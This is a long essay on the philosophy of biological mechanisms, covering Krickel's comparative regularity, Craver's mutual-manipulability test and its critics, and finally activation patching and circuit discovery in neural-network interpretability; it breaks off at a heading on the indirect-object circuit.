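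Krickel agrees that interrupted regularity would be enough to make a general explanation true. But she doesn't require it, because in most failures of release nobody can identify what interfered, and perhaps nothing did.

### Syphilis, cancer and reasoning backwards

Krickel's solution starts from an example that the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed in 1959. Only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease that causes dementia and paralysis, so anyone who predicted paresis from syphilis would usually be wrong. Syphilis still explains paresis, because everyone with paresis got it from syphilis. Salmon gave much the same answer for individual patients, and Krickel extends it to types, calling the result reverse regularity.

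Her account of cancer has the same structure. A carcinogen enters healthy tissue and damages a cell's DNA. When the cell divides, its daughter cells inherit the damage and begin to divide abnormally. The tissue develops dysplasia, an abnormal growth of cells, and eventually cancer. Krickel quotes Mina Bissell and William Hines, who wrote in 2011 that radiation, oxidation and other things damage our cells throughout life, yet most people live for decades without cancer. The mechanism usually fails to produce cancer, but Krickel holds that this sequence precedes every case of cancer.

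Doctors reason backwards in this way when they infer the cause of a symptom. But a symptom seldom has only one possible cause, and reverse regularity fails when there are several. Dizziness can come from a sudden fall in blood pressure, an inner ear disorder, a sedative or too much alcohol. Even neurotransmitter release has other possible causes, such as a scientist's electrode or a lightning strike.

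Cancer may be a counterexample too. The 2015 review *Can Peto’s paradox be used as the null hypothesis* cites growing evidence that random epigenetic changes can drive cancer. These change which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. If some cancers begin this way, DNA damage does not precede every case. It would still be strange to conclude that DNA damage doesn't explain cancer in general, so the requirement that every instance come from one mechanism is too strong.

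Requiring only that the mechanism produce most instances of a phenomenon wouldn't work for dizziness, because there may be no single mechanism behind most cases. Krickel also allows that many different one-off causal chains might together bring about a phenomenon more often than its mechanism does, though she admits that a real biological example is hard to find.

### Comparing with the alternatives

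Krickel's solution is to drop the fixed percentages and compare a mechanism with its rivals. She defines two relations:

- **Comparative regularity:** the mechanism brings about this phenomenon more often than it brings about any other phenomenon.
- **Comparative reverse regularity:** the phenomenon comes from this mechanism more often than from any other mechanism or type of causal sequence.

On Krickel's account, a mechanism type explains a phenomenon type if and only if comparative regularity, comparative reverse regularity, or both hold. Comparative regularity is a comparison between the different outcomes of one mechanism, and comparative reverse regularity is a comparison between the different origins of one phenomenon.

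Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times and releases transmitter on 100 of those occasions, and ten further releases have some other cause. The forward success rate is 10%, but looking backward, 100 of the 110 releases, or about 91%, came from the firing mechanism. By Krickel's definition, the mechanism explains release because the backward comparison is 100 to 10 in its favour.

The result of the forward comparison depends on how we classify the 900 failures. If "no release" is a type of outcome, the mechanism brings it about nine times as often as release, and release fails the comparison. Krickel thinks the failures don't form a single type, so she counts release as passing both comparisons. One could add that an impulse that releases nothing hasn't brought about a phenomenon. But in the cancer case, she says the failures do belong to one type, which Bissell and Hines call occult, or hidden,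 cancer. The cancer mechanism therefore fails the forward comparison and explains cancer only by the backward one.

Krickel also gives a reason for thinking that these comparisons make explanations true. If the forward comparison holds, the mechanism would not explain anything else better, and if the backward comparison holds, nothing else would explain the phenomenon better. This improves on a bare percentage and fits how doctors choose between diagnoses. The backward reason is more convincing, because someone who asks why a patient has paresis wants to know what caused it and doesn't care that syphilis has other, more common effects.

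The forward comparison also depends on what counts as another phenomenon. Every heartbeat both moves blood and makes a sound, so the heart produces the two effects equally often. Taken literally, the definition would then exclude both. Krickel seems to have in mind outcomes that exclude one another, so that each run of a mechanism has only one.

### Release without an impulse

The ten other releases in the example are invented, but neurons do release transmitter without an impulse. Krickel's evidence that all release comes from one mechanism is that biology textbooks mention only one. However, *Frequency of Spontaneous Neurotransmission at Individual Boutons Corresponds to the Size of the Readily Releasable Pool of Vesicles* (2024) describes two mechanisms, one of which needs an impulse. In the other, called spontaneous release, a vesicle fuses with the membrane without electrical stimulation,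 and several studies suggest that at least some of the molecular machinery is different.

Spontaneous release is slow but not negligible. The experiments in *Fast retrieval and autonomous regulation of single spontaneously recycling synaptic vesicles* measured both spontaneous and impulse-triggered release at individual synapses. At the lowest calcium concentration reported, there were on average 0.52 spontaneous releases a minute, and an impulse had a 15% chance of causing a release. So if a synapse receives fewer than about 3.5 impulses a minute (0.52 / 0.15), or one every 17 seconds, most of its releases are spontaneous. If it receives 60 impulses a minute and the 15% chance stays the same, impulses cause about nine releases a minute, far more than the 0.52 that occur spontaneously.

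Some synapses may never pass Krickel's test for regularity. In the recordings described in *Single synapse evaluation of the postsynaptic NMDA receptors*, about 20% of the sites released transmitter spontaneously but never in response to an impulse. These synapses might specialise in spontaneous release, or they might respond to impulses too rarely for the recordings to capture it.

Across a whole active brain, release by the textbook mechanism is probably still more common than spontaneous release. But it is odd for the truth of the textbook explanation to depend on how active the neurons are. If a drug silenced most of an animal's neurons for an hour, spontaneous release might be more common during that hour, but nobody would say the textbook explanation had become false.

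Krickel could reply that the textbooks explain only release triggered by an impulse. Physiologists would probably say the same. But the backward comparison would then favor the mechanism by definition, because release without an impulse would no longer count as an instance of the phenomenon. She could instead count both kinds of release as one mechanism, since a vesicle fuses with the membrane in both, but then the impulse would not be part of what all instances of the mechanism have in common.

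### Sequences that happen once or twice

A chain that happens only once can pass both comparisons even when there is nothing general to explain, as with the lunch, the walk and the laundry truck that led to Roland Barthes's death. If we treat that combination as a type, its only run ended in his death, so the forward comparison is one against none. If the phenomenon is his death, the backward comparison is also one against none.

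To exclude such cases, the sequence must also meet the requirement of factual regularity, which means it has happened more than once. Krickel introduces this requirement early in the paper and probably means to keep it, but her final definition doesn't repeat it. Even with the requirement, a sequence that has happened only twice would support a general explanation if it has no rivals, while one that has happened a million times might not if it loses both comparisons.

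This follows from dropping all minimum percentages, and Krickel can accept it. Her definition concerns what makes an explanation true, not how much evidence anyone needs before believing it. Two occurrences would be poor evidence that nothing else causes the phenomenon.

### Several mechanisms for one phenomenon

Krickel worries that her definition excludes multiple realisation, in which different mechanisms bring about the same phenomenon. In her example, insects see with compound eyes made of many small units called ommatidia, while other animals have eyes without them. If one kind of eye accounts for more instances of vision than the other, the less common kind fails the backward comparison, though it surely explains how the animals that have it see.

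The problem is smaller than Krickel suggests, because a mechanism has to pass only one of the two comparisons. If both kinds of eye produce vision more often than anything else, both pass the forward comparison. The same applies to what she calls multifunctionality, in which one mechanism brings about several phenomena. Cells copy their DNA before dividing, and sometimes they wrongly copy parts of it again. Krickel cites the biologists Mazurczyk and Rybaczek, who argue that the same mechanism is responsible for both. Repeated copying is the less common outcome, so it fails the forward comparison, but it passes the backward one if it always comes from this mechanism.

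The difficult cases are mechanisms that fail both comparisons. Suppose 1,000 people in a city take a drug, and 50 of them become dizzy from it while the other 950 feel nothing. Inner-ear disorders make 5,000 people in the city dizzy. By Krickel's definition the drug doesn't explain dizziness, although its effects on the brain may be well understood and a doctor would be right to mention them.

Krickel suggests that we can recognise multiple realisation by a difference in context. Insects are one context for vision and mammals are another, and repeated copying happens only in abnormal surroundings. Similarly, we could consider only the people who take the drug. If inner-ear disorders make ten of them dizzy, the drug is the more common cause, by 50 cases to 10. But almost any cause can meet the definition if the context is narrow enough. Among neurons that have just been struck by lightning,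 lightning may well be the most common cause of release. Perhaps it does explain release in those neurons, but then the definition excludes very little unless we specify which contexts are legitimate.

### How finely to draw types

Each of these problems depends on how we sort individual events into types. Krickel separates two questions about this sorting, namely when two runs belong to the same type and how much detail the description of a type should include.

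Krickel thinks that whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends on their parts, activities and organisation as well as the phenomenon they bring about. If the phenomenon alone settled it, she argues, all mechanisms for vision would be of the same type, and multiple realisation would be impossible. But on her view we have to decide whether one extra protein makes a different type of mechanism. We also have to decide how detailed the description should be. Biologists call the copying of a gene into RNA "transcription", a term that covers many sequences that a more detailed description would separate.

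These choices can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 firings and 100 releases, there are also 300 releases from other causes.

| How we sort the events | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 failures are one type of outcome | 100 against 900 | Forward comparison fails |
| The failures are twelve types, with 75 of each | 100 against 75 | Forward comparison holds |
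| All 300 other releases have one type of cause, "accident" | 100 against 300 | Backward comparison fails |
| Each of the 300 has its own type of cause | 100 against 1 | Backward comparison holds |

The last row shows an advantage of Krickel's definition. Even if many different one-off chains cause most instances of a phenomenon, a mechanism can still explain it, because Krickel compares the mechanism with each chain separately. Grouping all the chains together as accidents would give the opposite result.

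Krickel says that she can't give a satisfactory account of types in the paper. She suggests looking at how scientists turn a general description of a phenomenon into something they can measure, and she expects the answer to depend partly on their knowledge, interests and available methods. She accepts that whether a mechanism explains a phenomenon will then depend on these things too. This weakens her earlier claim that the comparison is "in principle an objective and definite issue", because the counts are objective only after somebody has decided what to count.

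Many new mechanists would find this acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some of them deny there is a single correct level of detail for judging whether two mechanisms are the same. They think there are several legitimate ways to sort mechanisms, all constrained by the causal facts. Once we choose one, in their view, the facts determine which mechanisms belong together. Glennan took a similar view of historical explanation.

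Krickel's account is vulnerable to someone choosing the types after seeing the counts, to get the result they want. A sensible rule would be to separate failures only if they differ in a way that matters for other reasons. A missing vesicle and a vesicle that doesn't fuse are different failures, since a physiologist would look for different causes. But dividing 900 failures into two groups leaves at least 450 in one of them. Bringing every group below 100 would take at least ten groups, and nobody has an independent reason to draw that many distinctions. So if the failures count as outcomes at all, release passes only the backward comparison, as cancer does.

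### Ephemeral, regular and reversely regular mechanisms

Krickel returned to the subject in *Types of Mechanisms* (Krickel 2018), a chapter of her book *The Mechanical World*. The chapter begins from the minimal definition, on which almost anything causal is a mechanism. An ion diffusing through a membrane channel and so creating a difference in voltage is a mechanism, but the channel alone is not, because it is only one entity and produces nothing. Barthes's death also qualifies, as an ephemeral mechanism.

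The chapter therefore allows one-off mechanisms, which the paper had left undecided, and uses regularity to distinguish kinds of mechanism. A regular mechanism passes the forward comparison and a reversely regular one passes the backward comparison. Krickel argues that philosophers need these narrower kinds because a mechanism that happens once can't support a general explanation. People also say that mechanisms fail, which implies that mechanisms are supposed to do something, and the minimal definition can't account for this.

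For that purpose Krickel adds functional mechanisms, which fulfil a function such as pumping blood. She considers an account on which a thing's function is its contribution to an organism's goals, and points out that contributions can be accidental. For example, a man who stumbles may avoid a falling branch, but avoiding branches isn't the function of stumbling. She therefore combines the account with regularity, which rules out the stumbling case because stumbling doesn't usually save anyone, and people who avoid branches usually do it in other ways.

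The division could settle much of the disagreement between Glennan and Andersen, since Glennan could keep the word "mechanism" for one-off chains and Andersen could say that scientists mostly study the regular and reversely regular kinds. But a reviewer of *The Mechanical World* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks that the chapter doesn't advance the debate and that its most interesting idea is in the footnotes, where Krickel says that mechanism types are only our descriptions of similarities between individual mechanisms. The reviewer finds this view attractive and wishes she had defended it at length.

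Andersen also wanted recurrence to distinguish mechanisms from the causes around them, and Krickel's comparisons can't do this. She assumes that we already know, in each case, which mechanism caused which phenomenon. Without that assumption, a sequence that runs from an animal's conception to a release in its brain would win the backward comparison against the textbook mechanism. It would have more instances, because conception is among the causes of every release in the animal's brain, whether or not an impulse triggered that release. To leave conception out, we need some other way of deciding where the mechanism starts and what belongs to it.

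## Drawing boundaries by intervention instead of recurrence, 2007 to the present

Making a neuron fire opens its calcium channels, and blocking those channels prevents it from releasing transmitter. But making the neuron fire has no effect on the animal's conception, which suggests a reason to leave conception out of the mechanism of transmitter release. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver turned comparisons of this kind into a general test of what belongs to a mechanism. His test is the main alternative to Andersen's proposal that recurrence separates a mechanism from the causes around it.

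### Interventions

Craver took the idea of an intervention from Woodward's 2003 theory of causation, on which X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X. An intervention has to change X in such a way that any change in Y must be due to X. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (2025), Kistler quotes Woodward's four conditions. Suppose researchers toss a coin (I) to decide who takes a sleeping pill (X), and then record how long people sleep (Y):

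1. I causes X. The toss determines who takes the pill.
2. I overrides the other causes of X. People can't choose for themselves.
3. I affects Y only through X. The researchers don't also give the pill-takers quieter rooms.
4. I is independent of anything else that affects Y by another route. The coin doesn't favour tired people.

If all four conditions hold and the pill-takers sleep longer, the pill caused the extra sleep. The same reasoning excludes the blue spot on Hitchcock's cue ball, since wiping it off would not change the ball's path.

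Woodward's theory is about causes that come before their effects, but a mechanism's parts are not related to the whole in that way. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use the example of a balloon that pops after Anna heats it with a hair dryer. The heating caused the pop, and the gas law, which relates temperature to pressure and volume, helps to explain it. But the gas law does not explain why gases expand when they get hotter. That requires describing how the molecules move, and their motion is part of the gas's behaviour, not an earlier cause of it. Craver called this relation between a component and the whole constitutive relevance, and he wanted an experimental test for it.

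### Testing from both directions

Under Craver's test, known as mutual manipulability, something is a component if it meets three conditions. It is part of the system whose behaviour we want to explain. Some intervention on what the part does changes that behaviour, which researchers test with bottom-up experiments. Some intervention on the behaviour also changes what the part does, which they test with top-down experiments.

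In word-stem completion, a memory task, people see the first few letters of a word and supply the rest. If a brain region becomes more active whenever people do this, and reducing its activity makes them slower, the region passes both tests and so is a component of the mechanism.

Stopping someone's heart would stop them completing words, but asking them to complete words has little effect on their heart. Craver therefore classed the heartbeat as a background condition, which the task needs but which isn't part of its mechanism. This classification is slightly doubtful, because a hard test in front of a stern examiner may well raise someone's pulse. Since the heart is part of the person, it would then meet all three conditions.

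When people do a task, more blood flows to the brain regions that are working, and MRI scanners detect the increase. But preventing the increase doesn't stop people from doing the task, so Craver excluded it from the mechanism too.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that top-down experiments, as Craver had described them, are impossible. The argument is roughly this:

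1. A component's activity is part of the phenomenon.
2. The top-down test requires an intervention on the phenomenon that affects the component only by way of the phenomenon.
3. A whole can't change unless at least one of its parts changes.
4. So anything that changes the phenomenon also changes some of its parts directly, and it breaks Woodward's third condition.

Philosophers call such a change "fat-handed", because it is like trying to press one piano key with a fist. Most people in this debate also think that a whole and its parts can't cause one another, which would rule out the whole changing the part. For example, the rising phase of an action potential causes its later fall but not the action potential itself, which includes the rising phase.

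One response is to relax the definition. Woodward suggested in 2015 that an intervention on a whole may also change its parts, as long as it affects nothing else independently. Kistler reports the complaint that this credits wholes with effects that are really due to their parts. In 2020, Baumgartner, Lorenzo Casini and Krickel instead accepted fat-handed interventions as evidence, provided each one directly changes at most one thing at every lower level. Kistler objects that interventions on real animals don't meet this condition. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when its head is touched. The touch sets off several sensory neurons at once, and each neuron has many channels that open together.

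### Between the input and the output

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, gave a simpler answer in 2021. They pointed out that experimenters don't intervene on the worm's whole response. They tap its head, which is the input, and they watch for the backward movement, which is the output. The response is everything that happens from one to the other, and a component is something that lies causally between them. Three kinds of experiment can show that a neuron does:

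1. Researchers tap the head while silencing the neuron, and the worm fails to back up or does so differently.
2. They stimulate the neuron without a tap, and the worm backs up.
3. They tap the head and leave the neuron alone, and they record it firing as the worm backs up.

Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim, so none of them requires anyone to intervene on a whole.

A matching condition also requires the neuron's activity in the first two experiments to be of the same kind as its activity in the third, and in an overlapping range. A tap might make a neuron fire in an oscillating pattern of bursts, while an experimenter gets the worm to turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. Someone who described both as "activation" would wrongly think the results matched. Similarly, brushing the worm with a hair makes a sensory neuron fire faster, but it can't produce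 the extreme overstimulation that can kill the neuron.

This condition deals with the quickened pulse. An examiner might raise someone's heart rate by a few beats a minute, but stopping the heart, which ruins their performance, is far outside that range. Speeding up the heart also doesn't make anyone complete words.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revised test can still go wrong. If lying between the input and the output only means being on some causal path between them, they say, the third experiment and either of the first two would be enough, and the matching condition has no purpose. If it means that influence actually passes through the component, all the experiments together may not be enough. We can illustrate their abstract counterexample with a worm that has two neurons, A and B, both tested in three different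 liquids. A tap always makes B fire.

| Liquid | When A fires | What the worm needs in order to back up | Test that A passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All the time, tap or no tap | A and B both firing | Silencing A prevents the movement |
| Second | Only if someone stimulates it | A firing | Stimulating A produces the movement |
| Third | Whenever there is a tap | B firing | A fires during the response |

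Neuron A passes every test and its activity matches throughout, yet a tap does not make the worm back up via A in any liquid. The mistake is to combine results from different conditions. If researchers kept to one liquid and blocked B, they would find that tapping the head made no difference to whether the worm moved. A practical scientist would probably take this precaution anyway, but it requires repeating the same set-up and knowing which differences between set-ups matter.

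### Components and background conditions with the same results

Craver and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary, because some components fail it. Someone with two healthy kidneys can lose one and still keep the concentration of their blood plasma steady, because the other takes over. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals, also fails the test. Pedalling can't move the bicycle without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket doesn't make the bicycle move.

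Craver and colleagues count both as components. If we set the results beside those from the memory task, they fall into pairs.

| Candidate | Does changing it change the outcome? | Does the input change it? | Craver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain region in the memory task | Yes | Yes | Component |
| One of two kidneys | No | Yes | Component |
| Extra blood flow in the brain | No | Yes | Not a component |
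| Bottom bracket | Yes | No | Component |
| Heartbeat in the memory task | Yes | No | Background condition |

So the two answers alone don't separate a kidney from the extra blood flow, or a bracket from a heartbeat. A further experiment can separate the first pair, because removing a kidney makes an enormous difference if a surgeon has already removed the other one. The second pair is harder to separate. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component because it takes part in an event between the pedalling and the movement. But the heart is beating throughout the memory task, and gravity, wind and friction with the road all affect a bicycle between the pedalling and the movement. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that this criterion would greatly increase the number of components.

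The obvious remedy is to exclude gravity because, unlike the bracket, it isn't part of the bicycle. Craver and colleagues gave up that option when they redefined a phenomenon as a process. They had a good reason, since no single object does the eroding when a riverbank erodes, and synaptic transmission involves two cells. Unless we decide that the brain completes the words rather than the person, the remedy also wouldn't exclude the heartbeat, because the heart is part of the person.

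Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that makes use of the original objection. Because nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, they define the components as a smallest set of parts such that every cause of a change in the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set. To test a proposed set, researchers look for a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any member of the set. If they keep failing to find one, they have reason to think the set is right. On this theory both kidneys are components and the bracket isn't, although a mechanic might expect the bracket to count.

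The difference matters in disputes about where the mind ends. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Smart argued in 2022 that a wearable holographic display can be a component of someone's thinking while they predict a protein's structure, and cited the revised test in support. Baumgartner and Casini object that the test can't settle such a question fairly because it gives only a sufficient condition, so it could show that the display is a component but not that it isn't.

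### Causes all the way through

Other recent criticism concerns what kind of relation the revised test detects. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) argues that the test removes the incoherence by turning constitutive relevance into ordinary causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. Şerban thinks this does mechanistic research no harm, because the strength of that research lies in its methods for investigating complicated causal structures. Kistler is less satisfied, because a model that contains only a chain of causes cannot represent levels, such as an ion channel being a component of a neuron, which is itself a component of the worm's response. Kistler proposes building a separate causal model for each suspected component, then merging the models using what researchers know about where and when things happen.

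This disagreement has little effect on where the boundaries are drawn, because silencing the worm's neuron prevents the response whether the neuron is a cause within the process or a part of a larger whole.

### Who chooses the input and the output?

The revised test applies only after someone has chosen an input and an output. Craver and colleagues call these start-up and terminal conditions, much as the 2000 definition did, and place them outside the mechanism. Experiments then determine which of the things in between are components. If the input is the tap on the worm's head, the sensory neuron is a component. If the input were the researcher's decision to tap, the researcher's hand would also be a component, since stopping the hand would prevent the response. If someone chose the worm's conception as the input, the growth of its nervous system would lie between the input and the output.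 No experiment shows that any of these choices is mistaken.

The boundary also depends on the choice of input in the death of Roland Barthes. If the input is his leaving the lunch, the guests are outside the mechanism, but if it is the invitation, a guest who delayed him is inside it. It is some progress that the mechanic who repaired the truck that morning is excluded either way, since nothing about the lunch caused the repair. But nothing about the lunch caused the truck to be on that street either, so the truck would have to be included as the bracket was, by taking part in an event between the input and his death.

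Craver is a perspectivalist about functions, meaning that he thinks what a system is for depends partly on what investigators want to explain about it. Bechtel and others go further and hold that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms, rather than finding them in nature. One can be a perspectivalist without going that far. For example, neurons influence their neighbours through electric fields as well as through synapses, and the mechanisms for these two kinds of influence cut across each other. We choose which one to study, but that choice doesn't determine what happens when we block a channel.

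### Function and strength of interaction

Appealing to function still requires choosing a phenomenon. In Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, an item's function is a capacity that helps to explain some capacity of the system containing it. The heart's pumping, but not its sound, has a function in the circulation of blood. In a doctor's diagnosis, however, the sound matters, so we need to know which capacity of which system we are explaining before we can identify an item's function.

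Herbert Simon's 1969 idea of near-decomposability seems to offer a way to draw boundaries that don't depend on which question is being asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it among the core ideas behind recent work on mechanisms. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are stronger than the interactions between them. In a house with thick walls, for example, the air within each room soon reaches an even temperature, while heat passes slowly between rooms. Someone with enough thermometers could locate the rooms without knowing what the house was for.

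This method doesn't require recurrence, because one could measure the interactions among the parts of a house that will never be copied. But it works best for things whose parts stay together, unlike a chance meeting between a pedestrian and a truck. It can also draw the wrong boundary for a particular phenomenon. The heart and brain interact strongly, because the brain depends on the heart from one second to the next, but Craver wanted to exclude the heart from the mechanism for the memory task. In synaptic transmission, the boundary has to cut through two cells, even though each is more tightly connected internally than to the other.

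### The quarter-neuron passes again

Even with the input and output fixed, there are many ways to divide up what lies between them, so Franklin-Hall's complaint about the choice of parts and levels still applies. In 2007 Craver had set out four standards for a real part: scientists should be able to detect it with several independent devices, they should be able to use it to change other things, it should exist outside contrived laboratory conditions, and it should have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall divides a neuron into four chunks and shows that a chunk meets the first three standards as well as a protein channel does.

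Stability looks more promising as a standard, but a weak version excludes nothing, because any chunk is stable in some respects. Requiring the most stable parts possible would leave only particles and the laws of physics, whereas biologists explain neurons using proteins, which fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall therefore tries an intermediate version, which requires a part's relevant properties to be stable under all the conditions in which the whole neuron's behaviour is stable. The quarter-neuron meets this standard too, because its capacity to pass on a signal lasts about as long as the neuron's capacity to release transmitter, even though much else about it changes from moment to moment.

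Intervention doesn't help here. Exposing the dendrites to transmitter changes the state of the second quarter, disabling that quarter prevents release, and stimulating it in the right way produces release. The second quarter therefore lies causally between the input and the output in the sense Craver and colleagues require. They could reply that it is a component, just clumsily described, and that seems right. If so, the test identifies which stretch of the causal nexus belongs to the mechanism, but we need another reason to describe that stretch in terms of channels and vesicles.

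Recurrence might give a reason to count channels, but not quarters of neurons, as parts. The same kinds of channel do similar things in many different cells, while nobody has found a use for generalizations about quarters of neurons. But this argument only favors parts that recur, and Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms are made of such parts.

### Do experiments need repetition?

The three experiments on the worm require at least three runs, because researchers have to leave the neuron alone in one, silence it in another and stimulate it without a tap in the third. They have to assume that these runs are of the same type. If they aren't, the results can mislead the researchers, as the example of the three liquids showed.

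This is a strong point for Andersen, whose argument about picking out mechanisms was partly about how scientists work. In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright goes further and argues that equations based on interventions are well suited to the regularities a mechanism produces when it runs repeatedly, but badly suited to the mechanism itself, meaning the parts and arrangement that give rise to those regularities. Baumgartner and Casini also say that Woodward's tools don't apply to an event that happens only once.

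But the repetition that experiments need differs slightly from what Andersen asked for in 2012. Researchers can produce the repeats themselves, so a process that had never happened before could quickly pass the test. Causal facts can also hold without any repeats. Cartwright owns a camping torch that lights up when someone turns a handle, but only if the battery is low. Cartwright always checks the battery before setting out, so nobody ever turns the handle. It is still true, and useful to know, that turning it when the battery is low would produce light.

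A claim about what would have happened in one case can be true whether or not anything similar happens again. For example, if the truck had stopped, Barthes would have crossed the street safely. Woodward's theory requires only that something could have changed the truck's speed in the right way, not that anyone tried to change it. Craver and colleagues accordingly say that they developed their account "for tokens, not types", and that being causally between two events is a relation among particular events.

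They have a further reason for not defining this relation by frequencies. Hans Reichenbach had tried to do so in 1956. On his definition, B lies causally between A and C if

P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

so that B makes C more likely than A does, and once B has happened, A makes no further difference. Salmon objected that things can happen the hard way. Suppose a footballer's shot goes in off the referee's head. Hitting the referee made a goal less likely, yet the ball reached the net by way of his head. Adding up similar shots wouldn't reveal this about the one that went in, and someone who watched it would know.

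When two events happened only once, people usually work out what lay between them from what they already know. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa points out that we all know the fuzzy dice hanging from a car's mirror are not part of what drives the car, though probably nobody has run paired experiments on them. He argues that scientists often identify components in a similar way, by asking what would best explain their results. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane fixed and recorded the current. It flowed inward when the surrounding solution contained sodium, outward when the sodium was removed, and inward again when it was restored. They couldn't measure the movement of sodium directly, but they inferred it because they knew that sodium ions carry a positive charge and how concentrated they were on each side of the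 membrane.

Even this example includes three runs, and the background knowledge came from many more, so Andersen can fairly point to the repetition. Defenders of one-off mechanisms can reply that whatever we learn about a single case through repetition was already true of that case.

Recurrence still has one advantage over intervention, which is that the features several cases share, as with the overheated reactors, suggest where to place a mechanism's input and output. These features don't settle the choice, since researchers interested in why valves stick would choose an earlier input.

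Nobody can tap a worm and also not tap it at the same moment, so even a claim about a single case has to rely on comparisons with other cases. But researchers can run an artificial neural network twice on the same input and replace a single internal value the second time, a method known as activation patching.

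## Finding the parts of a neural network that produce a behaviour, from 2020

Activation patching is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which an automatic training process sets. Programmers choose the general layout, but nobody writes the steps the finished network uses to recognise a dog or complete a sentence, so researchers have to discover them by experiment.

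In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began a research programme on what they called circuits. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a curve-detecting circuit that the group found in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and no programmer had specified it as a separate part.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as a description of a mechanism, which they define as the organisation of internal values and operations that produces the behaviour. This definition, like the minimal one in philosophy, doesn't mention regularity, but the usual methods for finding circuits depend on regularity.

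### A nexus in which every value can be read

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the kind of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. For each token in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers read from the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for the next token.

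If we leave out some rescaling, the final stream is a simple sum:

final stream = initial numbers for the token + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Whatever one component adds is therefore available to every later component, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) draws a connection from each component to all later ones. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by later standards, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. Each head has three separate inputs, and the network has 32,491 connections if we count those to each input separately.

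A neural network is much like Salmon's causal nexus, with attention heads in place of the air molecules and shouting players in the broken-window example. Almost every component has some effect on almost every output, and most of these effects have little to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. But a run of the network begins with the prompt and ends with the scores, whereas the history of the broken window goes back indefinitely.

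Researchers can also read and change any value inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these observations are exact and the experiments perfectly reproducible. A biologist who can't say where a mechanism ends may lack measurements, but interpretability researchers can measure everything in the network and still have to decide which of the 32,491 connections belong to the mechanism.

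### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour, prompts that produce it, contrasting prompts, and a numerical measure of the output. For example, GPT-2 small usually completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) contrast such prompts with copies in which the first year ends in 01. They measure the probability of valid endings minus the probability of invalid ones.

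*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that activation patching takes three runs. Researchers first run the network on an original prompt (the clean run) and store all its internal values. They then run it on a contrasting prompt (the corrupted run). Finally, they repeat one of these runs but replace one component's value with its value from the other run.

Suppose the measure is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. The researchers repeat the corrupted run with the clean value of one attention head, and the measure rises to 2. The share of the difference that this head restores is

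(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

or 75%. The shares of different components need not add up to 100%. A head in an earlier layer might also restore 75%, because it has its effect by way of this one.

Researchers can also put the corrupted value into the clean run, to test whether the behaviour depends on the head. These two experiments resemble stimulating a worm's neuron without a tap and silencing it during one. They can give conflicting results. If another head does the same job, the measure might fall only from 3 to 2.5, an eighth of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, just as removing one of two healthy kidneys has little effect on the blood.

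Testing thousands of connections by hand would take too long. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a method called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and deletes a connection if the measure changes by less than a chosen threshold. This requires a separate run for every connection it tests. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once:

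estimated effect ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × (sensitivity of the measure to that value)

The estimate uses values from two ordinary runs and gets all the sensitivities from one backward calculation. It can be inaccurate when the effect isn't proportional to the change.

The parts of a network affect a behaviour to different degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold for including a part in the circuit. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, and nothing in the network makes one threshold correct.

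The last step is to measure how much of the behaviour the circuit produces on its own. Researchers replace the values outside the circuit with corrupted or average ones, then divide the circuit's score on the behaviour by the full model's. If the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, the circuit is 75% faithful. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

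### The indirect-object circuit

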